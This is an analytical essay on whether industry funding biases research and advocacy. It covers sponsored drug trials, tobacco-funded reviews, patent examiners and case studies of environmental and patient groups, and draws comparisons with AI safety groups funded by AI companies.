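One finding is harder to explain this way. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. A better drug or a weaker comparison should improve the results and the conclusions together. A gap between them suggests that somebody interpreted the data generously, though the company might have picked researchers who were already inclined to do that. Only six papers measured this, so the evidence is limited.

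The differences are far larger in research on tobacco. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995, and checked whether the authors had links to the tobacco industry. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts:

| Authors' links to the tobacco industry | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not conclude this | Rate |
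|---|---|---|---|
| Links (31 reviews) | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| No links (75 reviews) | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Dividing 94% by 13% shows that reviewers with links were about seven times as likely to reach the industry's preferred conclusion. The BMJ article puts it at 88 times, but that is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of each conclusion instead of its rate. The odds were 29 to 2 for reviewers with links and 10 to 65 for the rest, and

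$$\frac{29/2}{10/65} \approx 94$$

Adjusting for other features of the reviews lowers Barnes and Bero's odds ratio to 88. Odds ratios become very large when one of the rates is close to 100%, so quoting one as if it were a ratio of rates can greatly exaggerate an effect. A sevenfold difference in rates is still enormous. It might be an underestimate, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, and some of the 75 reviewers may have had undiscovered industry links.

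Unlike the drug trials, these reviews drew on a common body of published research, so differences in the underlying experiments are less likely to explain their different conclusions. But the tobacco companies could have found the few scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write reviews. Barnes and Bero suspected that the industry was flooding the literature with reviews that supported its position.

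*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris commissioned the consultant Frank Sullivan in 1997 to review the risk factors for sudden infant death. His first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and smoking around the baby after birth were independent risks. He changed his conclusions after the company's scientific executives commented on the draft and met with him. Selection can't explain the change, since the same author was writing on the same topic before and after the meeting. Sullivan might have heard a good scientific argument in between, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it happened to favour the company paying for the review.

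The pattern continues with e-cigarettes. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a 2019 analysis of 94 publications found that 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts reported potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by the tobacco industry. These are again raw rates, and the two sets of researchers may have been asking different questions.

### Jobs that people hope to get

A tie to industry can matter before any money is paid. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave to work for the law firms that file applications for inventors. According to Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, the sample covered more than a million applications and over 10,000 examiners, of whom around 1,000 left for law firms.

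Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Each claim in a patent application describes something the inventor wants the exclusive right to, and examiners can insist on removing some claims. Tabakovic and Wollmann report in an appendix that examiners also removed 1.42 fewer claims from applications by their future employers.

Several of Tabakovic and Wollmann's results count against the innocent explanation that good examiners go to work for firms with good inventions. The extra patents were of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker during recessions, though the quality of a firm's inventions has no obvious reason to follow its hiring. As they explain in a brief for the Cato Institute, examiners also showed much of the same leniency to firms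 that never hired them but were located near the one that did. An examiner who wants to move to a particular city has a reason to please every possible employer there, but admiration for one firm's clients would not explain leniency towards its neighbours.

This is stronger evidence of influence than any of the comparisons of sponsored research, because Tabakovic and Wollmann could see the same official making many similar decisions. It also suggests that a company can benefit without offering anybody anything. A person who reviews an AI company's safety claims and would like to work there in two years might behave like the patent examiners. The comparison is limited because examiners make thousands of routine decisions that few people look at, while a lenient review of a famous AI model could damage the reviewer's reputation, including with the company.

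### How honest people become biased

None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this experimentally in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

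The students had good reason to guess accurately, but those playing the motorcyclist still guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver. Other pairs learned their side only after reading the papers, and their guesses differed by about $7,000. Most of the bias therefore seems to have entered while the students were reading. Someone who already has a side notices the facts that help it and remembers them better, then makes an honest estimate from one-sided information.

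A safety researcher whose salary comes from an AI company's donation might read that company's test results in the same way. The researcher would feel impartial, so a sincere statement that "the funding doesn't affect my judgement" is weak evidence. But the effect on a researcher could well be smaller, because the students had openly opposed roles, which researchers reviewing test results usually don't.

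Gifts can also create a sense of obligation. In *You Owe Me* (2017), Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt asked participants to choose between two producers' products for somebody else. A small gift from one producer made participants favour its product, even though a bad choice would hurt the person they were choosing for and they understood why they had received the gift. The producer promised no further gifts, so participants had nothing to gain by returning the favour.

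### Technology research and AI safety

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academic work on AI with the tobacco industry's historical methods for influencing public health research. They found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had received money or awards from these companies or had worked for them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

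This figure measures how many people have ties, not whether those ties changed their conclusions. It also suggests that researchers might struggle to find enough computer scientists without ties for a comparison like Barnes and Bero's, which included 31 reviewers with ties and 75 without.

Casper and colleagues describe a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching AI policies. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were. Readers should have had this information. But the other twelve, whom Casper and colleagues do not accuse of hiding anything, signed the same text, so the article might have made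 the same argument without the five.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies shape research by choosing whom to fund. They also give an example of how a company could tilt the results of its own studies. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a looser threshold of 10%. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter procedure that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of these election studies found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The uncorrected probability was 1.5%, which would normally count as significant. The corrected value was 7.6%, so the researchers did not count the result as an effect, although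 it would have passed the threshold used in the well-being study.

Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, and researchers may have had sound reasons to treat the studies differently. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also chose these examples to illustrate an argument. To measure this, someone would have to go through all of Meta's published studies and count how often the standard was stricter for harms than for benefits.

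No one seems to have published a measurement for AI safety advocacy comparable to the work of Bertrand and colleagues, or even to the simple count by Barnes and Bero. To attempt one, researchers would need dated records of each group's funding and a set of proposals, such as bills or official consultations, on which both the companies and the groups had taken positions. They could then check whether groups moved toward a company's position after receiving money connected to it.

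The main obstacle to a similar study of AI safety groups would be the small size of the field. Bertrand and colleagues used 71,195 pairs of comments to estimate the change in wording, and could only just distinguish it from chance. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a study with 700 pairs would have about ten times the error, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. It could reliably detect only a change of 0.7 standard deviations or more, over ten times what Bertrand and colleagues found. If it found no effect, AI safety groups could still be softening their comments as much as the average corporate grantee does.

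## What happened when environmental groups took money from the companies they criticised?

Statistics on corporate grants rarely show whether the money or the friendly opinion came first. The history of a single group sometimes does, because memos, policies and arguments have dates. For decades, environmental groups have been making deals with the companies they criticise, and journalists have investigated several of them closely.

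*Protest Inc* (Dauvergne and LeBaron, 2014) argues that activist groups have come to look, think and act like corporations, and that the solutions they propose increasingly fit global capitalism instead of challenging it. One of its examples is the conservation group WWF, which takes money from Coca-Cola. But Dauvergne and LeBaron deny that companies are duping activists. They think activists pursue companies at least as eagerly as companies pursue them, because partnerships bring money and influence and because activists judge for themselves that modest demands are more realistic. Their argument treats activism as a single category, so it doesn't predict how a particular donation will affect the group that accepts it.

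The arrangements below differ in how much money changed hands and who knew about it:

| Group and company | Money from the company | Did supporters know? |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy, 2007–2010 | About $26 million | Not until 2012 |
| Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and McDonald's, from 1990 | None | Yes |
| EDF and nine oil and gas companies, from 2012 | None to EDF; about $2.1 million for the first university study | Yes |
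| Nature Conservancy and BP, about 1990–2010 | Nearly $10 million in cash and land | It was on the group's website, but some missed it |
| Greenpeace | Accepts none from any company | Yes |

### The Sierra Club's gas money

The Sierra Club, the oldest and largest environmental group in the United States, started its Beyond Coal campaign in 2002 to stop new coal-fired power plants. The Club's board decided that natural gas might have to help replace coal until renewable energy could take over. Burning gas in power plants releases much less carbon dioxide than burning coal, and many environmentalists at the time called gas a "bridge fuel".

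In 2007 the Sierra Club began accepting money from people and subsidiaries connected to Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest gas companies in the US. According to Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*, most of it came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and it helped pay for the Club's Beyond Coal campaign. The Club kept the donations anonymous. In 2009, while the money was still arriving, the Club's executive director, Carl Pope, went on trips with McClendon to promote gas over coal.

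The Club's New York branch, the Atlantic Chapter, was coming to the opposite view. Gas companies wanted to drill there by fracking, pumping water and chemicals into rock to release the gas. In October 2009 the chapter called for a ban. Burger (2012), who co-chaired the chapter's task force on gas drilling, writes in *Fracking* that the national organisation replied that this was "not consistent with existing Club policy" and told the chapter not to mention its resolution in public. A month later a delegation from the chapter went to San Francisco and found that most members of the national board knew very little about fracking.

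Michael Brune became executive director of the Sierra Club in March 2010 and met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days. Soon afterwards the Club removed the word "bridge" from its energy policy and started a campaign on the harms of gas drilling. In August Brune persuaded the board to end Chesapeake's donations and refuse another $30 million, which he says the company had promised verbally. The refused money was about a quarter of the Club's annual budget, and the Club had to cut staff. Chesapeake says the decision to end the funding was mutual.

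The Club did not tell its members about any of this until February 2012, when the story appeared in Time. A reporter writing in CounterPunch (2012) accuses the Club of trying to mislead its members about the money as late as two days before the Time story.

Brune told Time that the gift came with no conditions and hadn't led the Club to promote gas. The timing partly supports his account. In September 2010, a month after the Club gave up the money, the board's chair, Robin Mann, still described gas in a memo as a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". If the Club had backed gas mainly because of the donations, its support should have faded faster. The Club had also begun to toughen its policy that spring, while $30 million was still on offer.

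It is harder to tell whether the donations had bought support in the first place. Brune writes in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* that the board made its original decision on gas around the time the donations began, which is too vague to show which came first. No one can know whether the national office would have listened to New York sooner without the money. The board's ignorance of fracking looks more like inattention than bribery, but a group has less reason to investigate a fuel if its findings could cost it millions.

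Chesapeake could benefit from the gift even if nobody at the Club changed their mind. When a critic questioned the donations at the company's annual meeting in June 2012, McClendon had no regrets. "We're in a market share struggle with coal," he said, according to Marks (2012), adding that the campaign had stopped 150 new coal plants and that the demand would go to gas. This is a selection effect, in which Chesapeake found a group that sincerely wanted to fight its competitor and paid it to fight harder. Some people similarly suspect that AI companies fund safety groups whose proposals would burden their rivals.

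### Unpaid work with McDonald's

In 1990 McDonald's was still selling its burgers in polystyrene foam boxes. EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* describes how a grassroots campaign called "McToxics" had turned many schoolchildren against the boxes. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group of lawyers, scientists and economists, set up a joint task force with the company to reduce its waste.

The terms were cautious on both sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, McDonald's would not pay EDF and could not use EDF's name for promotion. The company did not promise to follow EDF's advice, and the two had not agreed to publish a joint report.

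About three months into the project, McDonald's told EDF it planned to expand foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF argued against this in calls and meetings over the following days. Customers carried 60% of the packages out of the restaurants, so the company could never recycle those, and paper packaging would cut the bulk by 90%. McDonald's dropped its plan and announced in November that it would phase out the foam boxes.

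This is unusually good evidence that a partnership changed what a company did, because we know what McDonald's was about to do instead. There is no sign that EDF softened its position, since it had long preferred paper. But the outside campaign probably made EDF's arguments more persuasive, which fits the radical flank effect. The president of McDonald's US operations said that some studies found foam environmentally sound, but that customers "just don't feel good about it".

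The longer-term figures come from the partners themselves. EDF's *McDonald's & Environmental Defense Fund Mark 10th Anniversary Of Landmark Alliance* reports that McDonald's eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging in ten years and reduced restaurant waste by 30% by recycling cardboard. McDonald's might have made some of these changes anyway, since lighter packaging can also save money.

The claims for WWF's partnership with Coca-Cola are weaker. It began in 2007 with $20 million in funding, and FoodBev, a trade news site, reports that Coca-Cola added $3.75 million to extend it to 2012. A profile by Concordia, which promotes partnerships between companies and nonprofits, lists as the partnership's impact a 21.4% improvement in Coca-Cola's water efficiency and a 6% fall in emissions. But it measures both from 2004, three years before the partnership began. A better test would compare companies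 that worked with an environmental group to similar companies that didn't, but no such study seems to exist.

EDF made refusing payment a general rule. It told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it never took contributions from companies it worked with, or from companies whose operations its positions would affect (*Oil-Company Donations Raise Questions About Scandal and Charity*, 2010). EDF's *Corporate giving policy* now allows some corporate gifts outside the United States after a review, but none from fossil fuel companies.

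Even with the rule, EDF needs companies to keep agreeing to partnerships, because it is known for them. The McDonald's project was a famous success, and EDF went on to recruit partners such as UPS, Starbucks and Dell. The rule also doesn't cover foundations that a company's owners control personally. The Walton Family Foundation, whose money comes from the founders of Walmart, has funded EDF, and Walmart is one of EDF's corporate partners.

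### Measuring methane with the gas industry

Whether the Sierra Club was wrong about gas depends partly on how much of it leaks. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps at least 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years. EDF's *Measuring Methane* estimates that a leak rate of 2.3% would erode much of gas's climate advantage over coal. In 2012 EDF began organising a series of studies to measure the rate.

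The University of Texas published the first study in September 2013. Nine energy companies paid 90% of its $2.3 million cost and EDF paid the rest. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Study delivers good, bad news on climate-impacting methane leakage from gas wells* (2013), the scientists controlled the design, data and analysis, with advice from a panel of six academics. But an update to DeSmog's *Frackademia* (2013) points out that the study also had a steering committee, made up of lead scientist David Allen, two EDF employees and nine industry representatives, some of whom were lobbyists and public relations staff.

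The team estimated that American gas production released 2.3 million metric tons of methane a year, about 10% less than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated. Newly fractured wells released much less than expected while workers prepared them for production, but valves and leaking equipment released more. The team's own measurements accounted for only 0.96 million tons of the total. It used the EPA's figures for the types of emission it hadn't studied, which partly explains why the two estimates were close.

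*UT Scientists Measure Methane Emissions From Fracking* (Satija, 2013) reported that critics objected to the study within minutes of its publication. The researchers replied that they needed the companies' money and participation to get onto the sites. They had a point, since most earlier studies had relied on measurements from public land nearby. But the companies had volunteered, offered the team a list of sites to choose from and knew roughly when it was coming. Anthony Ingraffea, an engineer at Cornell University, told Climate Central that companies would naturally take researchers to the wells with the best equipment. The researchers acknowledged in the study that their sites might not be representative.

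Two years later, Howard (2015) also argued, in *University of Texas study underestimates national methane emissions at natural gas production*, that a sensor failure had made the study's readings too low. The instrument sometimes measured leaks incorrectly, and Inside Climate News' *Landmark Paper Underestimated Methane Leaks from Gas Production, Study Says* quotes Howard as saying that the error always produced an underestimate. In 2016 Allen was accused of fraud for disregarding warnings about the equipment, but the EPA's inspector general declined to investigate. A faulty sensor could have misled a team without industry funding just as badly.

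EDF criticised the industry in public while the research continued. Ten days after the study came out, EDF accused the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil and gas lobby, of making false claims about it. He had told congressional staff that the study "proves" fracking is safe for the environment, and EDF (2013) replied that he had picked out the low measurements and ignored the high ones.

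The later studies' findings were also much worse for the industry. In 2018 EDF combined the series and estimated that 2.3% of American gas leaked between the well and the customer, about 60% more than the EPA's estimate of 1.4%. Philanthropists paid for most of the series, though individual companies funded some of the academic teams and more than 50 companies gave access to their sites. The researchers also took measurements from aircraft and from downwind of sites, which made them less dependent on what companies chose to show them.

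The 2018 estimate was higher partly because the official method missed "super-emitters", the minority of sites that leak heavily, sometimes because of a malfunction. Scientists who visit by appointment are unlikely to find broken equipment. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities*, which estimated emissions from methane measured in the atmosphere, also put the American oil and gas total above the EPA's figure, by 70% for that decade. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2022), a study led by EDF scientists, found that small wells produced only 6% of the country's oil and gas but emitted around half of the methane from well sites.

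The companies' control of access therefore seems to have distorted the first study more than their payments did, though the two came together and nobody can fully separate their effects. An evaluator who takes no money from an AI company could have the same problem if they test only the models the company offers, on dates it knows in advance.

Some critics objected more to EDF's remedy than to its measurements. After the 2018 results, EDF emphasised that companies could find and repair leaks, and that the lost gas was worth over $2 billion. DeSmog's *Methane Leaks from Oil and Gas 60% Higher Than EPA Estimates* reports that Wenonah Hauter of the campaign group Food & Water Watch wanted an immediate moratorium on fossil fuel development. Working with the industry might have made EDF less willing to call for a moratorium. But EDF preferred practical deals with companies long before the methane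 research, so its response is weak evidence of industry influence.

### The Nature Conservancy and BP

BP gave the Nature Conservancy nearly $10 million in cash and land over about two decades. The oil company also had a seat on the Conservancy's International Leadership Council, according to CorpWatch's *Nature Conservancy faces potential backlash from ties with BP*, a reprint of a 2010 Washington Post article. The Conservancy worked with BP to limit the damage from gas drilling in Wyoming and Colorado.

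In 2001 worried officials at the Nature Conservancy quietly held focus groups, in which most members said a partnership with BP was "inappropriate", but the partnership continued. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing an enormous oil spill. The Conservancy's chief executive, Mark Tercek, wrote in a post that "now is not the time for ranting" and did not mention BP. After a blogger complained on the Conservancy's website that it hadn't adequately disclosed its ties to the company, an official described them. Tercek then named BP in another post and called for an energy policy that relied less on oil.

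The Conservancy had little financial reason to fear losing BP's support, although Tercek's first statement is what one would expect from a group protecting a donor. BP's gifts of about $500,000 a year were roughly 0.1% of the Conservancy's annual revenue, which was over $500 million. The Conservancy had always avoided confrontation, and its relationship with BP probably mattered more to it than the money, because it wanted a say in what energy companies did to the land they controlled.

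### Greenpeace's refusal

Greenpeace accepts no money from companies, governments or political parties. Its *Our values* explains that it relies on individuals and foundations, and screens large private gifts for anything that could compromise its independence. It will work with a company that is willing to change, but promises to resume campaigning if the company reverses course. Greenpeace tries to maintain that threat, unlike the groups that worried Trumpy, which let their campaigns lapse in return for access.

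A group that refuses corporate money still depends on its other donors. Greenpeace's mission includes ending "all nuclear threats", so it would probably lose supporters if it published a report in favour of nuclear power, however good the evidence was.

A group that refuses corporate money also doesn't keep that money out of the movement. *Managing Protest* (Balsiger, 2014) describes how companies under attack look for friendlier groups to support. Walmart responded to environmental criticism by giving more to conservation programmes. Mining companies fund moderate local groups to try to marginalise radical ones. If every confrontational group refused this money, the moderate ones might receive more of it.

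### Secrecy and revolt

The Sierra Club's secrecy did damage whether or not the money influenced the Club. A politician who heard Pope praise gas in 2009 could not have known that a gas executive was paying for the Club's main campaign. In the methane research, by contrast, critics knew who had paid and immediately raised what proved to be the important question of who had chosen the sites.

But disclosure alone didn't drive many supporters away. Two months after the oil spill, a Nature Conservancy executive told the Chronicle that fewer than a dozen members had cancelled their memberships over the group's ties to BP. Most members in the focus groups had disliked the partnership, but apparently not enough to leave. They may also have agreed with the Conservancy that working with oil companies protected more land.

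The Sierra Club's members helped change its policy almost two years before they learned that it had taken industry money. Many activists in the New York chapter lived where companies wanted to drill, and the chapter could pass its own resolutions and send its own delegation to the board. The members also needed a new director who was willing to listen. A research group with no members has nobody who could organise this kind of opposition.

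## What happened when health groups took money from drug, soda and tobacco companies?

Drug and device companies partly fund most large patient advocacy groups in the United States. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 groups with annual revenues of at least $7.5 million. Of these, 86 (83%) reported receiving money from industry, and 13 more published nothing about their donors. Only one group stated that it refused industry money.

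At least 37 of the groups also had a current executive of a drug, device or biotechnology company on the board, and only 12 published a policy on conflicts between the group and its corporate donors. The groups' dependence on industry money is less clear. Of the 59 that published amounts, 11 received at least a tenth of their revenue from industry, 20 received less, and 28 gave too little detail to tell.

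Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, reviewed 26 studies and found that the share of groups with industry funding ranged from 20% to 83%. Only four of the studies examined whether funded groups took their sponsors' side. The groups generally did, but Fabbri and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality. In one of the four studies, a researcher asked eleven groups about a European proposal to let drug companies give patients more information. All six funded groups supported a larger role for industry, and none of the five unfunded groups did. But funded and unfunded groups hardly differed on broadcast advertising for drugs, which one group of each kind supported.

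Another of the four studies looked at 147 groups that opposed a plan to cut drug costs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and found that 110 (75%) had taken industry money. A random selection of patient groups might have produced a similar figure, since 83% of the large groups in McCoy's sample took industry money too. To show whether funding was linked to opposition, the study would also have needed to look at groups that supported the plan.

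Fabbri and colleagues point out that sponsors may simply choose groups that already agree with them. *Pharma Money Reaches Guideline Writers, Patient Groups, Doctors on Twitter*, by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reports that fewer than 8% of patient groups in one survey had felt pressure to adopt a donor's positions, and nearly 14% had turned down a contribution over conflicts of interest. This fits Fabbri and colleagues' explanation, since a company has no need to press a group that agrees with it. But a group that avoids awkward subjects without being asked would also report no pressure.

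### The American Pain Foundation

Opioids are powerful, addictive painkillers. American doctors began prescribing them much more widely for long-term pain in the 1990s. Overdoses of legal and illegal opioids killed more than 450,000 Americans between 1999 and 2019. Throughout the first half of this period, the American Pain Foundation told patients, journalists and politicians that doctors prescribed too few opioids and that people worried too much about addiction.

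The American Pain Foundation described itself as the country's largest organisation for pain patients. ProPublica's *The Champion of Painkillers* reported in 2011 that nearly 90% of the foundation's $5 million in funding for 2010 came from drug and device companies. A patient guide on its website, which three drug companies had paid for, said that opioids had no maximum dose when taken on their own. Senators Baucus and Grassley quoted the guide in 2012 when they began investigating the industry's payments to pain groups.

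The investigation continued for eight years and produced unusually detailed evidence, much of it from the companies' own files. *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers' Financial Relationships* (Grassley and Wyden, 2020) reports that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paid the foundation about $3.6 million between 1997 and 2012. Endo, another opioid maker, paid it $5.9 million. The foundation sent Purdue's president, Richard Sackler, progress reports on its lobbying and on the background material it had mailed to 1,200 health journalists.

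In 2007 the foundation and Purdue worked together on talking points for a monthly forum of drug makers and advocacy groups. The draft already included a complaint that doctors and patients wrongly believed opioids were addictive. A Purdue official suggested adding something about the "moral obligation to treat suffering", and a foundation employee did so.

This is direct evidence that a company influenced what a group wrote, but Purdue's suggestion only strengthened a message the foundation had been spreading for years. The foundation's 1998 business plan had set the goal of reducing the share of Americans who thought it was easy to become addicted to pain medicine. We can't tell whether the foundation held this view before Purdue funded it, because Purdue was its largest funder in its early years and there is no period of independence to compare with. An organisation of this size probably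 could not have existed without the industry.

Lynn Webster, a former president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine who defends the industry's funding, argued in Pain News Network's *Senate Report Finds Opioid Makers Paid Millions to Non-Profits* that many of the groups receiving it would not exist without it, because the government did not pay for their work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Nonprofits Helped Fuel the Opioid Crisis* describes how a patient started the American Chronic Pain Association at a kitchen table in 1980. Seventeen years later it still raised only $81,000 a year. If drug companies are the only donors willing to pay for a group like this to become a national organisation, they largely decide which patients' views the public hears.

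The American Pain Foundation closed on 8 May 2012, citing "irreparable economic circumstances". The senators had sent their letters earlier that day, but ProPublica's *Senate Panel Investigates Drug Company Ties to Pain Groups* called the connection unclear. The foundation's board had voted to dissolve it five days earlier, so the letters probably didn't cause the closure unless the board knew they were coming. Foreman (2012), in *Pain Foundation's Drug Money Was A Shame, But So Is Group's Demise*, regretted both the funding and the closure. Many people in severe pain needed an advocate, and they suddenly lost a large one.

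### Payments to the rest of the field

A separate Senate investigation by Claire McCaskill reported in 2018 that opioid makers had given about $10 million to advocacy groups. Some of the companies replied that they had set no conditions on the money, according to the Associated Press (*Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic*, 2018). Grassley and Wyden later put the total at about $65 million since 1997, but their figure also covers professional societies, other tax-exempt bodies and companies that sold related products.

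The opioid maker Purdue reported paying $2.1 million to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Most of the industry's support arrived between 2000 and 2002, while the Commission was preparing a guide to pain care. In the guide, the Commission told clinicians there was "no evidence that addiction is a significant issue" when patients took opioids for pain. In 2003 a spokesperson for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that researchers had not studied this risk well, so the lack of evidence was a poor reason for reassurance. The Commission's mistake was more dangerous than a campaign group's would have been, because hospitals had more reason to trust the Commission.

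Grassley and Wyden sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. AstraZeneca, which sold a new drug for constipation caused by opioids, paid the American Chronic Pain Association $215,000 over two years for programmes about that condition. The senators write that one resulting video "singles out" AstraZeneca's drug, but according to their own footnote, the narrator recommended two drugs, one of them a competitor's. Even if the advice was balanced, AstraZeneca still benefited from a video about a condition its drug treated.

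The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license doctors, received about $1.3 million from three opioid makers between 2007 and 2012. It stopped accepting money from drug companies shortly after the first Senate inquiry. Public scrutiny seems to have prompted the change, although the Federation could presumably give up the money more easily than a pain charity with no other large donors.

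### Who opposed the opioid guideline?

In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, proposed a guideline that advised doctors to limit opioid prescriptions for chronic pain. Lin and colleagues (2017) compared the comments of organisations that had received money from opioid makers with those of organisations that had not. Pain News Network's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study* gives the total as 158 organisations. ProPublica reports the overall results, and Fabbri and colleagues obtained separate figures for patient groups:

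| Organisations commenting | Number | Supported the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 158 | 80% |
| Funded by opioid makers | 45 | 62% |
| All others (calculated from the two rows above) | 113 | about 87% |
| Patient groups funded by opioid makers | 9 | 44% |
| Patient groups without industry funding | 17 | 88% |

Five of the nine funded patient groups failed to support the guideline, compared with two of the seventeen unfunded ones. If funding were unrelated to their positions, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But across all types of organisation combined, most of the funded ones still supported the guideline, even though it threatened their donors' sales.

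Lin and colleagues compared organisations at one point in time, so their results can't show whether industry money changed groups' positions or went to groups already inclined to hold them. Opioid makers had good reason to fund groups whose members relied on opioids, and those members had their own reasons to fear the guideline. Some of their fears proved justified. O'Reilly's *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray* reports that three of the guideline's authors later said others had misapplied it in ways that could harm patients. Some doctors had cut doses abruptly or dismissed patients. A group that opposed the guideline might therefore have been protecting its members, its donors or both.

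Two of the researchers, Caleb Alexander and Andrew Kolodny, also had a stake in the question. Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform* notes that they had written to the CDC declaring their "unqualified support" for the guideline. Kolodny also ran a campaign group that, according to Pain News Network, had helped draft the guideline. Their views don't change the counts, which others can check against the public comments, but may have made the researchers quicker to treat opposition as the position that needed explaining.

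None of the 45 funded organisations mentioned the money in their comments, and the CDC had not asked them to. Fabbri and colleagues contrast this with FDA advisory committee meetings, where 20 of 22 funded patient groups disclosed their ties, and attribute the difference to the agencies' disclosure requirements. The samples are small, but most groups seem willing to disclose their funding if an official asks.

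Patient groups can otherwise keep much of this information private. A 2010 law requires American drug companies to publish their payments to doctors, but not their payments to patient groups. Senators Grassley and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill in December 2024 to extend the law to those payments, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Grassley, Hassan seek to shine light on opioid makers’ financial conflicts* (2024).

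### Soda companies and the choice of subject

Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists, to work on obesity. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community*, quote internal documents in which the company described the network as a "weapon" to "change the conversation". Coca-Cola planned to present it to the public as an "honest broker". The network was useful to the company only while people believed it was independent, as Holdo's account of co-optation would predict.

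A sponsor can change a conversation without anyone making a false statement. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of Spanish health organisations that Coca-Cola funded between 2010 and 2016, which found that 70% of the articles they published focused on lack of exercise, rather than sugar, as a cause of obesity. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, so all of those articles could have been accurate. Organisations that specialise in exercise would also have written about it without Coca-Cola's money, and the 70% means little without a figure for similar organisations that took none.

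A change of position is easier to see at the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, which accepted $1 million from Coca-Cola in 2003. The academy had previously said that frequent sugary drinks could be a significant factor in children's tooth decay. Its president defended the deal by saying the evidence was "certainly not clear" on the exact role of soft drinks. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* relies on a campaign group's account and treats this as a policy change that Coca-Cola bought. The two statements can both be true, and a president's remark to critics isn't necessarily official policy. But the emphasis shifted in the donor's favour just after the gift.

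Most soda and food companies' gifts to patient groups are much smaller. *Food industry donations to patient advocacy organisations focussed on non-communicable diseases* (Del Giudice, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,709 donations from nine companies between 2000 and 2018, worth $10.7 million adjusted for inflation. The average gift was just under $4,000, an amount few sizeable groups would depend on.

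### A foundation with one donor

In September 2017 Derek Yach, who had led the World Health Organization's work against tobacco, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose stated aim was to end smoking. Its money came from Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro, which pledged $80 million a year for twelve years. The company was also launching products that heat tobacco without burning it, and the foundation funded research on them.

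The foundation presented itself as an independent scientific body. A twelve-year pledge offers more security than an annual grant, because the donor can't easily stop paying and so is less able to punish the recipient, but Philip Morris had already chosen what to pay for. *Heated tobacco products* describes the foundation's interest in promoting such products as a safer alternative to cigarettes, which matched the company's commercial strategy.

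Health bodies refused to work with the foundation almost immediately. The World Health Organization rejected it in 2017 and again in 2019, when the foundation proposed a collaboration. *Public health round-up* reports that the organisation's director-general also urged governments to refuse. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that their schools would not work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money.

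*The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes these refusals entirely to the foundation's funding and its role as a proxy for the industry, rather than to any judgement of its particular proposals. An international treaty on tobacco control already required governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, so officials had a rule to apply before the foundation had published anything.

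*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) later examined four years of the foundation's work. It found marked similarities to the tobacco industry's earlier attempts to influence science, including research that favoured the industry. The study looked for strategies from an existing list, which makes similarities easier to find, but the results give little reason to think the health bodies had misjudged the foundation.

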